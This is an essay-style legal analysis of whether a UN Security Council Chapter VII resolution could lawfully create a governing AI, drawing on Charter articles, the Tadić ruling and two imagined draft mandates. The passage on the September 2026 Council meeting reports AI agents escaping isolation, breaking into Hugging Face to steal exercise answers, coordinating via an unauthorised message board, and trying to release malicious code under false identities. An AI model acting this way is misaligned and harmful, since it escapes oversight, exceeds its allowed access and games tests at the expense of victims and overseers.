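# A Security Council Chapter VII Resolution as the Legal Basis for a Governing AI

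## The Council's binding powers and what a governing AI would need

The United Nations Security Council has primary responsibility for international peace and security. Five of its fifteen members are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly, in which all 193 UN member states have a vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Assembly can mostly only make recommendations to states. Its first resolution on regulating AI, from March 2024, is not binding, as the legal scholar Chesterman (2025) notes in *Silicon Sovereigns*. The Council, by contrast, can adopt a resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter (Articles 39 to 51), called a Chapter VII resolution, with decisions that every member state must carry out, including states that had no vote on them.

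A governing AI is an AI system with legal authority to issue orders that states must obey. Whether the Council could lawfully use its Chapter VII powers to create one depends far more on the UN Charter of 1945, and on how the Council and the courts have since interpreted and applied it, than on the technology.

### How Council decisions bind

The Council's power over states rests on the consent they gave in advance by joining the United Nations. In Article 24 of the Charter, members give the Council the main responsibility for peace and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25, they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. Article 24 also requires the Council to act in accordance with the UN's purposes and principles, and under Article 25 members must carry out its decisions "in accordance with the present Charter". A state that wanted to resist an AI's orders would appeal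 to these conditions first.

Under Article 27, procedural decisions need nine of the Council's fifteen votes. All other decisions need nine votes with no permanent member voting against. The text requires the "concurring votes" of all five permanent members, but by long practice an abstention does not block a resolution. A Chapter VII resolution is never procedural, so any permanent member can veto it.

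Before acting under Chapter VII, the Council must find under Article 39 that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then recommend measures or decide on them, but only its decisions are binding. Article 41 covers measures short of armed force. It says these "may include" cutting trade, transport, communications and diplomatic ties, and the judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal later ruled that the article also allowed the Council to create a criminal court. Article 42 covers armed force. The drafters of the Charter expected members to sign agreements placing troops at the Council's disposal, but Chesterman observes that no such agreement exists. In practice, the Council authorises willing states to use force.

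Article 29 also lets the Council set up any subsidiary organs it "deems necessary for the performance of its functions". Article 48 lets the Council choose whether all members or only some must carry out a decision. Members must also carry out decisions through the international agencies to which they belong. Article 103 gives Charter obligations priority over obligations under any other treaty.

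Wood and Sthoeger (2022), in *The Legal Nature of the Security Council*, explain that under that priority a conflicting treaty gives way for as long as the conflict lasts but does not become void. Sanctions might therefore suspend a state's right to navigate the Danube without affecting the rest of the Danube Convention. In the Lockerbie cases of 1992, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, provisionally held that Libya's duty to obey a Council resolution prevailed over a treaty on aviation security on which Libya relied.

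### What the law would have to supply

An AI model running on a server has no legal standing. To govern, it would first have to become a legally recognised body, and the obvious route is to make it a subsidiary organ under Article 29. That article does not define an organ, though the Council's organs so far have consisted of people. The AI would not need its own legal personality. Wood and Sthoeger point out that the Council has none either, because legal personality belongs to the UN and the Council's acts are the UN's acts. The same would presumably be true of the AI. Under the International Law Commission's articles on the responsibility of international organisations, which Wood and Sthoeger cite, an organ's official conduct counts as the organisation's own even when the organ exceeds its authority. The UN could therefore be responsible for orders that the AI had no authority to give.

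A governing AI would also need authority over states, and states would need to have a legal duty to obey it. The Charter offers less support for this, because Article 25 obliges members to carry out the Security Council's decisions but does not mention those of bodies the Council creates. An order from the AI would bind a state only if it counted as a Council decision or drew its force from one. The AI's authority would therefore depend largely on delegation, the Council's transfer of one of its own powers to another body.

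A Chapter VII resolution would bind governments, but private companies build most advanced AI. International law rarely applies inside a state without that state's consent, and Chesterman (2021) gives Chapter VII enforcement as the most prominent exception. Even with such a resolution, the United States and China would have to use their own laws to make their companies comply.

The AI would likewise rely on states for enforcement. It would have no police or treasury, so its orders could be enforced only if states applied sanctions or, as a last resort, force against whoever disobeyed.

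Finally, a governing AI would need rules for correcting it and for ending its mandate. The Charter has no article on how a Chapter VII measure ends. If the founding resolution has no such provision either, ending the mandate takes a new resolution, which any permanent member can veto. A careful drafter would include a sunset clause, which ends the mandate on a set date unless the Council votes to renew it.

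### Why use a resolution at all

States normally create an international authority by treaty, which is slow. Chesterman describes how the formal equality of states and the search for consensus push negotiators towards the lowest common denominator, over years or decades. Countries then ratify the treaty one by one, and it does not bind those that stay out. This is a serious gap for AI, since a single country with large data centres could decline to join and carry on as before.

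Amending the Charter would be even harder. Article 108 requires a two-thirds vote in the General Assembly, then ratification by two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. States have amended the Charter only three times since 1945, mainly to enlarge two of the UN's councils.

A Chapter VII resolution avoids all this because it needs no ratification, can bind all 193 members at once, and overrides their other treaties. Wood and Sthoeger quote another scholar, Ratner, on the Council's ability to "alter the international legal landscape instantaneously". The Council can also act quickly when no permanent member wants to use its veto. After North Korea attacked the South in June 1950, the Council adopted a resolution on 25 June and two more by 7 July. Those resolutions only recommended action, and the Council could move so fast partly because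 the Soviet Union, which would probably have vetoed them, was boycotting its meetings.

### Published proposals

There appears to be no published proposal for the Council to create a governing AI by resolution. Many designs exist for international AI agencies, but in them people hold the authority and regulate AI.

The closest proposals appear in *International AI Institutions*, a 2023 Institute for Law & AI survey by Maas and Villalobos. Turchin and colleagues wanted a UN-backed control agency, "functionally equivalent to a world government designed specifically to contain AI". Nindler proposed an enforcement agency for safe AI research and suggested that force under Chapter VII could support it in extreme cases. Chapter VII therefore appears in this literature as a means of enforcing a treaty, and Nindler did not treat it as the source of the agency's authority.

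The Millennium Project, a research group that studies the future, has also asked for strong powers. In 2024, its *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* called for a UN convention on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work) and a UN agency to enforce it, potentially with military capabilities. A year later, an expert panel under the group's head, Jerome Glenn, was more cautious. The panel addressed its report to the General Assembly (Millennium Project, *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations*, 2025) and requested an observatory, a certification system, a framework convention and a study of whether an agency would be feasible (Millennium Project, *AGI governance*, 2025).

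Others have drafted treaty text. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would halt AI development above a set amount of computing power. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would found a coalition of states with a technical body to maintain limits on AI research, and any member of the coalition's executive council could veto that body's decisions. Enforcement is underdeveloped in this work. Pearce (2025), in *Enforcing an AI Moratorium*, thought discussion of it was only just emerging and looked to the International Criminal Court for a model.

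The Council has often discussed AI but decided little. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists sessions from July 2023 to April 2025 and marks them "No voting". On 23 September 2026 the Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. At that meeting, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called for the licensing of frontier AI, the most advanced systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic urged the Council to establish safeguards, according to Pandey (2026) in *AI Leaders Urge UN For Global Safeguards*. The United States rejected international controls and China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

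Even the much more modest step of creating a dedicated Council subsidiary body on AI looks out of reach for now. *Aware but Unwired*, a 2026 report from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, concludes that the permanent members lack the necessary consensus, and recommends making better use of existing bodies. The Stimson Center reports that Guyana has suggested using AI to monitor how states carry out the Council's resolutions, which is far short of letting an AI give orders.

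### Two imagined resolutions

There is no real draft to examine, so the idea can only be tested on invented ones. More than one is needed because different rules limit a modest version and an ambitious version. In the table, a training run is the large computation that produces an AI model.

| Clause | Narrow mandate | Broad mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Finding | The Council determines that uncontrolled development of advanced AI is a threat to the peace. | The Council determines that advanced AI, and the conflicts it may cause or worsen, are a threat to the peace. |
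| 2. Body | It establishes an AI system as a subsidiary organ to license and inspect advanced AI development. | It establishes an AI system as a subsidiary organ to maintain international peace and security. |
| 3. Powers | The AI grants, refuses and withdraws licences for training runs above a size that the Council fixes. It may order inspections of data centres. | The AI issues binding orders on any matter that it judges relevant to peace. |
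| 4. Duty of states | States forbid unlicensed training runs on their territory, admit inspectors and carry out the AI's orders. | States carry out every order as if it were a decision of the Council. |
| 5. Enforcement | The AI reports violations. Only the Council can impose sanctions. | The AI may itself order states to apply sanctions and other Article 41 measures. |
| 6. Review | The Council can overrule any order. | None. |
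| 7. End | The mandate ends after five years unless the Council votes to renew it. | None. |

Most of the difference between the narrow and broad mandates lies in clause 3. Under the narrow mandate, the Council has already identified the danger and set the threshold, and the AI applies that decision to particular cases. Under the broad mandate, the AI decides what bears on peace, which is very close to the judgment that Article 39 assigns to the Council.

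Both drafts generously assume that the AI would follow its mandate. Bengio told the ambassadors in September that AI agents from leading companies had recently acted against their instructions. But a resolution appointing a governing AI might be lawful even if it were a terrible idea, because the Council's legal power to appoint the AI is a separate question from whether the AI would be safe.

### The legal argument in six premises

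The case for such a resolution runs like this:

1. There is a threat to the peace. Without that finding the Council cannot reach its powers under Articles 41 and 42.
2. The Council may create a new body in response. The Yugoslavia tribunal is the main precedent.
3. It may give that body binding powers. A court that tries individuals is one thing, and a body that commands governments is another.
4. Those powers may be general and lasting. The Council has laid general duties on all states before, in resolution 1373 on the financing of terrorism and resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction.
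5. No higher rule forbids it. The candidates are the Charter's own limits and jus cogens, the rules from which no treaty or resolution may depart, such as the ban on genocide. A resolution that overstepped the Council's powers would be ultra vires, beyond the legal powers of the body that acted.
6. The permanent members would allow it, and the result would stay correctable.

The argument needs all of the first five premises, which concern lawfulness, but the two drafts need them in different strengths. On premise 3, for example, the narrow mandate requires only that the Council may delegate the application of a rule it has already made, while the broad mandate requires that it may delegate rule-making itself.

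Premise 6 is partly a matter of politics and partly one of design. If a permanent member votes against the resolution, it fails and the question of its legality doesn't arise. If the resolution is adopted, any permanent member could use the same veto to block its repeal, keeping the broad mandate in force against the wishes of the other fourteen states on the Council.

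## Whether advanced AI counts as a threat to the peace

Article 39 requires the Council to find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace, or an act of aggression, and both imagined resolutions open with such a finding. A threat to the peace is the only one of the three that a technology could plausibly meet, and it is the basis for nearly all of the Council's sanctions. A breach of the peace generally means that armed forces are already fighting across a border, and the Council has found one in only four wars (Korea, the Falklands, Iran and Iraq, and Kuwait). The Council has condemned acts of aggression several times but has never based Chapter VII measures on one.

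### Who decides, and how freely

The Charter does not define a threat to the peace. At the 1945 San Francisco conference, some delegations wanted the text to list acts of aggression that would oblige the Council to respond. The majority refused so that the Council could judge each case.

The Security Council itself determines whether something is a threat to the peace. The UN Secretary-General can bring a danger to its attention under Article 99, and any government can call something a threat in a speech, but neither counts as a determination. The Council normally makes one by writing in the preamble of a resolution that it is "determining" that a situation threatens international peace and security, and then declares that it is acting under Chapter VII.

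Nobody routinely checks the facts behind the Security Council's finding that something threatens the peace. On 11 March 2004, hours after bombs killed nearly 200 people on trains in Madrid, the Council unanimously condemned the attack as the work of the Basque group ETA and called it a threat to peace and security. Islamist militants had carried it out, and the Council never corrected the resolution. The judges in Tadić, the first case before the Yugoslavia tribunal, said that such a finding must stay within the UN's purposes and principles, but this limits the Council only loosely.

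Under Chapter VI of the Charter, the Council can investigate and make recommendations about situations "likely to endanger" peace. It used that phrase for the COVID-19 pandemic in July 2020. If the Council said only that AI was "likely to endanger" peace, it would have no basis for either mandate.

### From wars to an epidemic

The Council's early findings of a threat to the peace mostly concerned wars between states, such as the fighting in Palestine in 1948. The Council imposed its first mandatory sanctions in 1966, when it found a threat in Southern Rhodesia, where a white minority government had declared independence from Britain. This was an important extension because the danger came from how a government treated the people under its rule and how neighbouring states might react, rather than from a foreign invasion.

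The meaning of "threat to the peace" widened quickly after the Cold War. On 31 January 1992 the Council met for the first time at the level of heads of state and government, and its members declared in a joint statement that "non-military sources of instability in the economic, social, humanitarian and ecological fields" had become threats to peace and security. The statement was not binding, but the Council's decisions that year were consistent with it. In March the Council found that Libya's failure to renounce terrorism and to answer requests over the Lockerbie airliner bombing was a threat to the peace. In December it found that the "magnitude of the human tragedy" in Somalia, which was suffering civil war and famine, was also a threat. Members were uneasy about the precedent, so the same resolution recorded the "unique character" of the Somali situation.

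In resolution 2177 of September 2014, the Council determined that the "unprecedented extent" of the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security. More than 130 states co-sponsored the text, and the vote was unanimous. This is the most helpful precedent for a similar finding about AI, because a virus has no army and no intentions. But the Council did not say that it was acting under Chapter VII, and it mainly urged states to send help and lift travel restrictions. It also tied the outbreak to the danger that unrest would undo the recovery of West African countries that had recently come out of civil war.

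The Council has often been careful to tie a general problem to a particular place. When it authorised action against Somali pirates from 2008, it found that piracy worsened the situation in Somalia and that this situation threatened the peace, without calling piracy itself a threat.

### The climate draft of 2021

Climate change is a closer parallel to AI than Ebola is, since it is worldwide, no single party is responsible for it, and it comes mostly from lawful business. On 13 December 2021, Ireland and Niger put to the vote a draft resolution on climate change. It would have asked the Secretary-General to make climate-related security risks a central part of the UN's work on preventing conflict. It did not invoke Chapter VII and would not have required states to cut emissions.

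Twelve members voted for the draft, Russia and India voted against it, and China abstained. Russia's vote was a veto, so the draft failed. India argued that climate policy belonged in the UN climate negotiations, where every state has a seat. Russia objected to treating a scientific and economic question as a security question.

The veto is better read as evidence of how members react to proposals to treat a whole field of economic life as a security matter than as proof that the Council lacked the power to adopt the text. A failed draft creates no rule of law. The Council had been willing to go further on a smaller scale in 2017, when its resolution on the Lake Chad region recognised climate change as one of the factors affecting stability there.

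### The Council's meetings on AI, 2023 to 2025

The United Kingdom convened the Security Council's first meeting on AI in July 2023. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked members to "exercise leadership on AI", UN News reported. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a briefing by Security Council Report, an independent group that tracks the Council, lists what followed, and the table adds the main meetings since the briefing. Arria-formula meetings are informal gatherings at which the Council cannot take decisions.

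| Date | Form | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 18 July 2023 | Formal briefing | Opportunities and risks of AI for peace and security |
| December 2023 | Arria-formula meeting | AI's effect on hate speech and disinformation |
| 19 December 2024 | Formal briefing | AI and international peace and security |
| 4 April 2025 | Arria-formula meeting | Safe, inclusive and trustworthy AI |
| 24 September 2025 | Open debate | AI and international peace and security |
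| 2 September 2026 | Informal dialogue | Practical uses of AI in preventing and resolving conflict |
| 23 September 2026 | Formal briefing | Safety risks of increasingly capable AI |
| 24 November 2026 | Open debate | Resolving conflicts amid rapid technological change |

Many of these discussions treated AI as a tool the UN could use. At the April 2025 meeting, several members thought it could help the Council in its own work and encouraged peacekeepers to adopt it for early warning. South Korea made the open debate that September the main event of its Council presidency, with its president in the chair and briefings planned from Guterres, Yoshua Bengio and the Stanford computer scientist Yejin Choi, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

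The Council has put little in writing about AI. In October 2024 it adopted a presidential statement, a text that all fifteen members agree to without a vote, in which it promised to consider scientific advances more systematically. In a joint statement on 31 December 2025, four members (Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece) recalled the Council's responsibility for peace and committed to keep following AI. The Stimson Center attributes the joint statement's careful wording to divisions among UN members over whether the Council should have any role in governing AI. Some would rather leave the subject to the General Assembly and specialised forums.

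AI has also come before the Council as part of older subjects. On 11 September 2026 the Council held a meeting on terrorism to mark 25 years since the attacks on the United States, and briefers were due to discuss militants' growing use of AI and drones, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). Because terrorism is already accepted as a threat to the peace, the Council needed no new theory of Article 39 to consider terrorists' use of AI.

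### The meeting of 23 September 2026

France held the Council's presidency that month and convened ministers to discuss the safety of AI itself. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, explained a month later in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (2026) that France had done so because of a run of accidents over the summer.

Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got past protections meant to isolate them from the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to steal the answers to an exercise they were trying to solve. Hugging Face investigated and counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days, Stanciuc reports. The UN's scientific panel on AI, a group of independent experts, said the agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From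 the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). OpenAI also confirmed that its agents were involved in a May incident at RubyGems, a public library of code.

In Barrot's second example, several versions of Anthropic's Claude model entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities, although they should have had no internet access. On the day of the Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained access to a government database of health statistics.

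France had two arguments for bringing the matter to the Council. Barrot wrote that the accidents showed AI models can act outside the limits their designers set, which made them a very real threat, and France judged the risk serious enough for the Council to take up. The Center on International Cooperation reports that France also argued at the meeting that AI spreads dual-use expertise, knowledge that can serve peaceful or harmful ends, in cyber security, biology and chemistry. The dual-use argument is legally stronger because it connects AI to weapons that the Council already treats as within its remit. The strength of the accident argument depends on how bad the next accident might be.

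Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the ministers. Bengio told the Council that it "faces an unprecedented threat", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic was more conditional, telling the Council that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole "if managed poorly".

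Their requests were much milder than their warnings. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Bengio wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared system for reporting them. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for common standards for measuring what AI systems can do, and for secure channels for governments and experts to share warnings. Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, along with ways to verify them. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, whose company was the victim in July, wanted companies to share full records of what their agents do. He also warned against basing decisions on science-fiction imagery, and thought the biggest risk was an "asymmetry of powerful AI" between a few companies or countries and everyone else.

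States could arrange all of this by agreement, without a finding under Article 39, and none of the speakers Xinhua listed asked for one. The meeting was a briefing and appears to have produced no resolution or presidential statement. Barrot called it the first step in a regulatory effort that would take time.

### Guterres's call and the missing finding

On 24 November, Guterres told the Council that states should work toward a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, "backed by credible and independent oversight". Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he linked three dangers to peace and security: the use of AI to choose military targets, the spread of falsehoods, and an uncontrolled race between companies and between countries. He said the Council had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising peace.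 But he wanted states to build cooperation through bodies that the General Assembly had set up, namely the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting open to every country.

As of early December 2026, no Security Council resolution appears to have found AI to be a threat to the peace. Security Council Report's August 2025 list of Council documents on AI contains one presidential statement and two meeting records, and accounts of later meetings mention no such finding.

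The legal groundwork is also missing. *Aware but Unwired* lists five gaps in how the Council deals with AI, and one is that the implications of AI for Article 39 "remain underdeveloped". The report explains that states designed the Council for identifiable actors, attributable conduct and recognisable threats. With AI, the actor may be a private company, the software may be hard to observe, and responsibility may stay in dispute. The report recommends that the Council clarify how these problems relate to findings of a threat, and consistently include AI risks in its work on particular countries. The Council addressed climate change in a similar way in the Lake Chad resolution.

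The report also argues that repeated debates can gradually shape customary law, the unwritten rules that grow out of what states do and accept as binding. That may be true, but debates alone cannot produce a finding under Article 39, which the Council has to adopt.

A drafter would have to decide what the threat is. It could be a specific incident, the uncontrolled development of advanced AI, or the lack of any authority that governs the world.

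### A specific incident

An actual AI incident would fit the Council's past practice best, because investigators could establish what happened and who was harmed, and the Council could say when the danger had passed. Suppose AI agents escaped from a company in one country and shut down hospitals and power stations in another, and the victim's government threatened to retaliate. The Council could call that a threat to the peace without broadening its past use of the term. It would not need to prove that a government had broken the law, since it called the Ebola outbreak a threat without finding anyone at fault.

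The incidents of 2026 are weaker candidates. The intrusion at Hugging Face lasted five days, hit a company and ended two months before the Council met. The Australian case comes closer to a threat to the peace because it involved a state's own database, but there was no sign of a military crisis between Australia and the United States. The Council has wide discretion and could have called either incident a threat, though that would have been an odd use of the term.

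In the Lockerbie case, the Council waited more than three years after the bombing and then based its finding on what Libya was still failing to do. After an AI incident, the Council might likewise find that a government threatens the peace by refusing to shut down a dangerous system or let investigators in. In the Madrid resolution, by contrast, the Council blamed the wrong group within hours of the attack, and AI agents that use false identities would make that mistake easier to repeat.

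An incident supports only a limited response, though. It could justify an order to switch off a system, an investigation, or sanctions on those who obstruct it. A five-year licensing scheme for every large training run in the world needs a broader finding, even if an incident persuades members to adopt the scheme.

### Uncontrolled AI development

Clause 1 of the narrow mandate relies on that broader finding, which has decent support in the Charter's text. Under Article 1, one of the UN's purposes is to take collective measures for "the prevention and removal of threats to the peace", and a threat by definition comes before the harm. If an AI system could help a small group make a biological weapon, or could permanently escape its developers' control, a Council that had to wait for the event would act too late.

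The finding has two problems. It would cover an enormous range of ordinary activity, most of it legal, including research that leads to new medicines. The word "uncontrolled" is also vague. It could refer to software that its developers cannot control, companies that no government regulates, or governments that no international body supervises. Only the first of these is clearly dangerous in itself.

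The Security Council has acted on general and future dangers before. In resolution 1373 it treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace, and in resolution 1540 it did the same for the spread of weapons of mass destruction, without limiting either resolution to one conflict. These precedents probably defeat any claim that Article 39 covers only particular crises, but they are not identical to the case of AI. By the time of those resolutions, states had spent decades writing treaties against terrorist acts and against chemical and biological weapons, so hardly anyone disputed what the danger was. No comparable agreement exists on AI, and the Council's members still differ over whether it is a security question at all.

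A careful drafter would therefore narrow clause 1. The Council could determine that developing AI systems that can escape human control, or substantially help someone make weapons of mass destruction, is a threat to the peace. That wording ties the finding to France's argument about dual-use knowledge and to the accidents of 2026. It also fits the remedy, because licensing large training runs might reduce both dangers but would do little about the falsehoods or military targeting that worried Guterres. The finding would then probably be lawful if the Council adopted it, though the climate vote suggests that adoption would be hard.

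### The absence of a global governor

Clause 1 of the broad mandate names advanced AI and the conflicts it may cause or worsen, which is vague but perhaps within the Council's discretion. Clause 3, however, would let the AI issue orders about disputes unrelated to AI, such as those over a border or a shared river. Under Article 39, the Council decides on measures to maintain or restore peace in response to what it has found, and a finding about AI gives no reason to put the AI in charge of unrelated disputes.

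To justify the whole mandate, the Council would have to find that the lack of an authority able to govern states effectively is a threat to the peace. As a finding under Article 39, this is circular because it defines the threat as the lack of the proposed remedy, although some people believe it and can cite much twentieth-century history in support. If the Council could define threats this way, it could also find one in the absence of a world tax authority or a world police force and then create one, and Article 39 would no longer limit its powers.

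The Charter's drafters also knew that there would be no world government. They wrote the sovereign equality of states into Article 2 and created a Council with certain powers to keep the peace among them. Treating that arrangement as a threat to the peace would let the Council use the Charter to replace the Charter's own design. The threat could also never end, since it would return as soon as the AI's mandate stopped.

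Resolutions 1373 and 1540 do not help here. Both were general, but the dangers the Council named in them were human acts, such as financing bombings or passing on nuclear material. Gaps in existing treaties were part of the reason for resolution 1540, but the Council identified the spread of the weapons as the threat and then told states to close the gaps. Guterres made the same distinction in November, when he described dangers from AI and asked for a framework to manage them but did not call the lack of a framework a threat to the peace.

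## The Tadić ruling on creating new bodies

Both imagined resolutions respond to the threat by creating a body with its own legal powers, a measure that no article of Chapter VII mentions. The best authority for such a measure is a decision of 2 October 1995 by the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), which the Council had set up by resolution two years earlier. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb café owner accused of murder, rape and torture, had denied that the tribunal was lawful, and its own judges ruled that it was.

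### Resolution 827

Yugoslavia broke apart in war in 1991. In July 1992 the Security Council warned that people who committed grave war crimes there would be individually responsible, and in October it set up a commission of experts to investigate. In February 1993 it decided that there should be a tribunal and gave the Secretary-General sixty days to propose how to set it up. In his report, he rejected using a treaty because negotiations would be slow and the states that mattered most might never ratify it. The case for using a resolution on AI is based on the same concern about treaties.

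In resolution 827, adopted unanimously on 25 May 1993, the UN Security Council (1993) created the tribunal for the "sole purpose" of prosecuting serious violations of the laws of war. It covered only crimes committed in the former Yugoslavia between 1 January 1991 and a date the Council would fix "upon the restoration of peace". In the preamble, the Council called the tribunal an ad hoc measure, one made for a single situation. China voted in favour but told the Council that a tribunal should be created by treaty and that this one must not become a precedent.

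The time limit was less strict than it looks because the Council left the end date open. The tribunal could therefore also charge crimes from the war in Kosovo, which began five years after the resolution. The tribunal closed on 31 December 2017.

The resolution's fourth paragraph also obliged all states to cooperate fully with the tribunal. This included a duty to comply with orders from the trial judges, according to the text reproduced in *Security Council Resolution 827 (1993)*, a teaching page from the International Committee of the Red Cross.

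### Tadić's challenge

German prosecutors were investigating Tadić when the tribunal formally asked for his case in November 1994. Germany suspended its proceedings and handed him over the following April. Two months later his lawyers moved to have the charges dismissed. The ICTY press release *Appeals Chamber Judges unanimously confirm the Tribunal's jurisdiction* (1995) lists their three grounds: the Council had established the tribunal unlawfully, it had wrongly placed the tribunal above national courts, and the tribunal could not try crimes committed in a civil war.

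On the first ground, the defence argued that only a treaty or an amendment to the Charter could create such a court. It said that nobody in 1945 had imagined the Council creating one, that the General Assembly had not made the decision, and that the Council had set up no court for other wars with similar atrocities. It also doubted that a political body could create an impartial court, or impose criminal liability on individuals at all.

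In the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion on Jurisdiction* (10 August 1995), three trial judges rejected the motion and declined to review the Council's actions. They wrote in paragraph 5 that the tribunal was a criminal court with a defined job and had no mandate to check what UN bodies do, as a constitutional court would. They said it was a political judgment for the Council alone whether Yugoslavia was an emergency and whether a tribunal would help.

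The judges answered most of the defence's arguments anyway, and two of their remarks bear on a governing AI. The defence had posed a hypothetical in which the Council made it a crime to have white hair. In paragraph 19 the judges replied that this tribunal could prosecute only breaches of rules that were beyond any doubt already part of customary law. In paragraph 20 they accepted that the Council could abolish the tribunal halfway through its work for wholly political reasons, just as national legislatures can abolish courts.

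### Could the tribunal examine its own creation?

The appeal went to five judges led by Antonio Cassese, an Italian scholar of international law. By four votes to one, they disagreed with the trial judges about review. Their reasons, in the ICTY's *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), begin with the meaning of jurisdiction. The trial judges had treated it as a matter of which crimes, places and dates a court may deal with, but the appeals judges said in paragraphs 10 to 12 that it is first of all a legitimate power to state the law. An invalidly created court would have no such power, so a challenge to its creation is a challenge to its jurisdiction.

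The judges said in paragraph 18 that every court has the power to determine its own jurisdiction, which lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The power is inherent in judging, so a court's statute doesn't need to mention it. An express clause might remove it, but the tribunal's statute had none.

The judges agreed that they could not act as a constitutional court over the Council. They claimed only an "incidental" power to examine the Council's decision as far as needed to decide whether they could try Tadić. The International Court of Justice had done much the same in its 1971 opinion on Namibia, where it disclaimed any power to review UN organs and then considered the objections to their resolutions. The judges also wrote in paragraph 21 that the wider the Council's discretion, the less a court can examine, though it can still examine a decision that manifestly contradicts the UN's purposes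 and principles.

In paragraph 28, the judges explained why the Security Council's powers have legal limits. The Council is an organ of an organisation created by a treaty, and that treaty serves as the organisation's constitution. Nothing in the Charter treats the Council as *legibus solutus*, unbound by law. The Council has "specific powers", which the judges contrasted with "absolute fiat".

The judges did not have to say how far those limits reach. Yugoslavia was at war when the Council acted, and by the time of the appeal Tadić no longer disputed that the war was a threat to the peace. The decision is therefore weak authority on what counts as a threat, and would do little to help a drafter defend a finding about AI. It is much stronger authority on what the Council may do once it has found a threat.

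### Why Article 41 was wide enough

Some lawyers believed that the Council had general powers under Chapter VII, beyond those listed in its articles. The judges saw no need for such powers because Article 39 directs the Council to Articles 41 and 42, which already give it a very wide choice of measures (paragraph 31). Creating the tribunal still had to fall under one of the listed powers. Article 42 did not apply because the tribunal did not involve armed force. The tribunal was also not a provisional measure under Article 40, which lets the Council call for a temporary standstill, such as a ceasefire, without settling anyone's rights.

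That left Article 41. The defence pointed out that its examples are all economic or diplomatic measures carried out by states. The judges answered in paragraph 35 that the list is only illustrative, because the article introduces it with "may include". They called it "a negative definition", meaning that the article requires only that a measure not involve armed force.

The judges were less certain about who may carry out a measure. They conceded that the examples in Article 41 gave the defence some support, since all of them are things that states do, but they found the article's opening words general enough to cover action by the UN itself. In paragraph 36 they added that if the UN may act through its members, it may all the more act directly through its own organs when it has the resources, and that action by states is only a second best. This argument is weaker than the judges suggested.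 States may well have agreed in 1945 to carry out the Council's decisions partly because they expected to keep control of how this was done.

Tadić's lawyers also argued that the tribunal had not brought peace, and Bosnian Serb forces had indeed murdered about 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica less than three months before the ruling. The judges replied in paragraph 39 that the Council chooses its means and that the legality of its choice does not depend on whether the measure succeeds. By the same reasoning, a resolution on AI would not become unlawful if the AI governed badly.

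### How a council without judicial power can create a court

The defence also argued that because the Council is not a court and has no judicial power, it could not give any to another body.

The judges answered by citing an earlier case about UN staff. In 1949 the General Assembly created the UN Administrative Tribunal to hear disputes between the UN and its employees. When the tribunal awarded compensation to American staff whom the UN had dismissed during the anti-communist investigations of the early 1950s, the United States and others resisted paying. They argued that the Assembly had no judicial functions and could not be bound by a body it had created. The International Court of Justice rejected both arguments in 1954. It said the Assembly had created the tribunal by using its Charter power to regulate staff relations, not by delegating a function of its own.

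In paragraph 38 the appeals judges applied this to the Council, reasoning that its function is to keep the peace and that a criminal court was an instrument for doing so. Their second example was the Assembly, which sent a peacekeeping force to the Middle East in 1956 despite having no military powers itself. On this reasoning, the creator can give a new body powers it lacks itself, provided the body serves a power the creator does have.

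In the same paragraph, the judges said that creating the tribunal did not mean the Council had delegated any of its own functions or powers. A court could be lawful on that basis because the Council could never have tried Tadić itself. This statement causes the most trouble for a governing AI, because the Council itself orders states to do things in the name of peace. An AI with that job would need to rely on the separate law of delegation.

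### "Established by law"

Human rights treaties give anyone accused of a crime the right to a trial before a tribunal "established by law". The defence took this to mean law made by a legislature, and European case law on national courts gave this reading some support.

The appeals judges replied in paragraph 43 that the UN has no legislature, since no organ is "formally empowered to enact laws directly binding on international legal subjects". The separation of powers that national constitutions require therefore cannot be the test for an international court. In paragraph 44 they considered a second reading, under which a court need only be created by a body with a limited power to take binding decisions, and they said the Council is such a body. They also noted that the General Assembly had elected the judges and approved the budget. In paragraph 45 they gave the reading they preferred,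 which is that a competent organ must create the court by the proper procedure and the court must be fair. The tribunal met this test because its statute copied the fair-trial guarantees of the main human rights treaty almost word for word and required judges of high character and impartiality.

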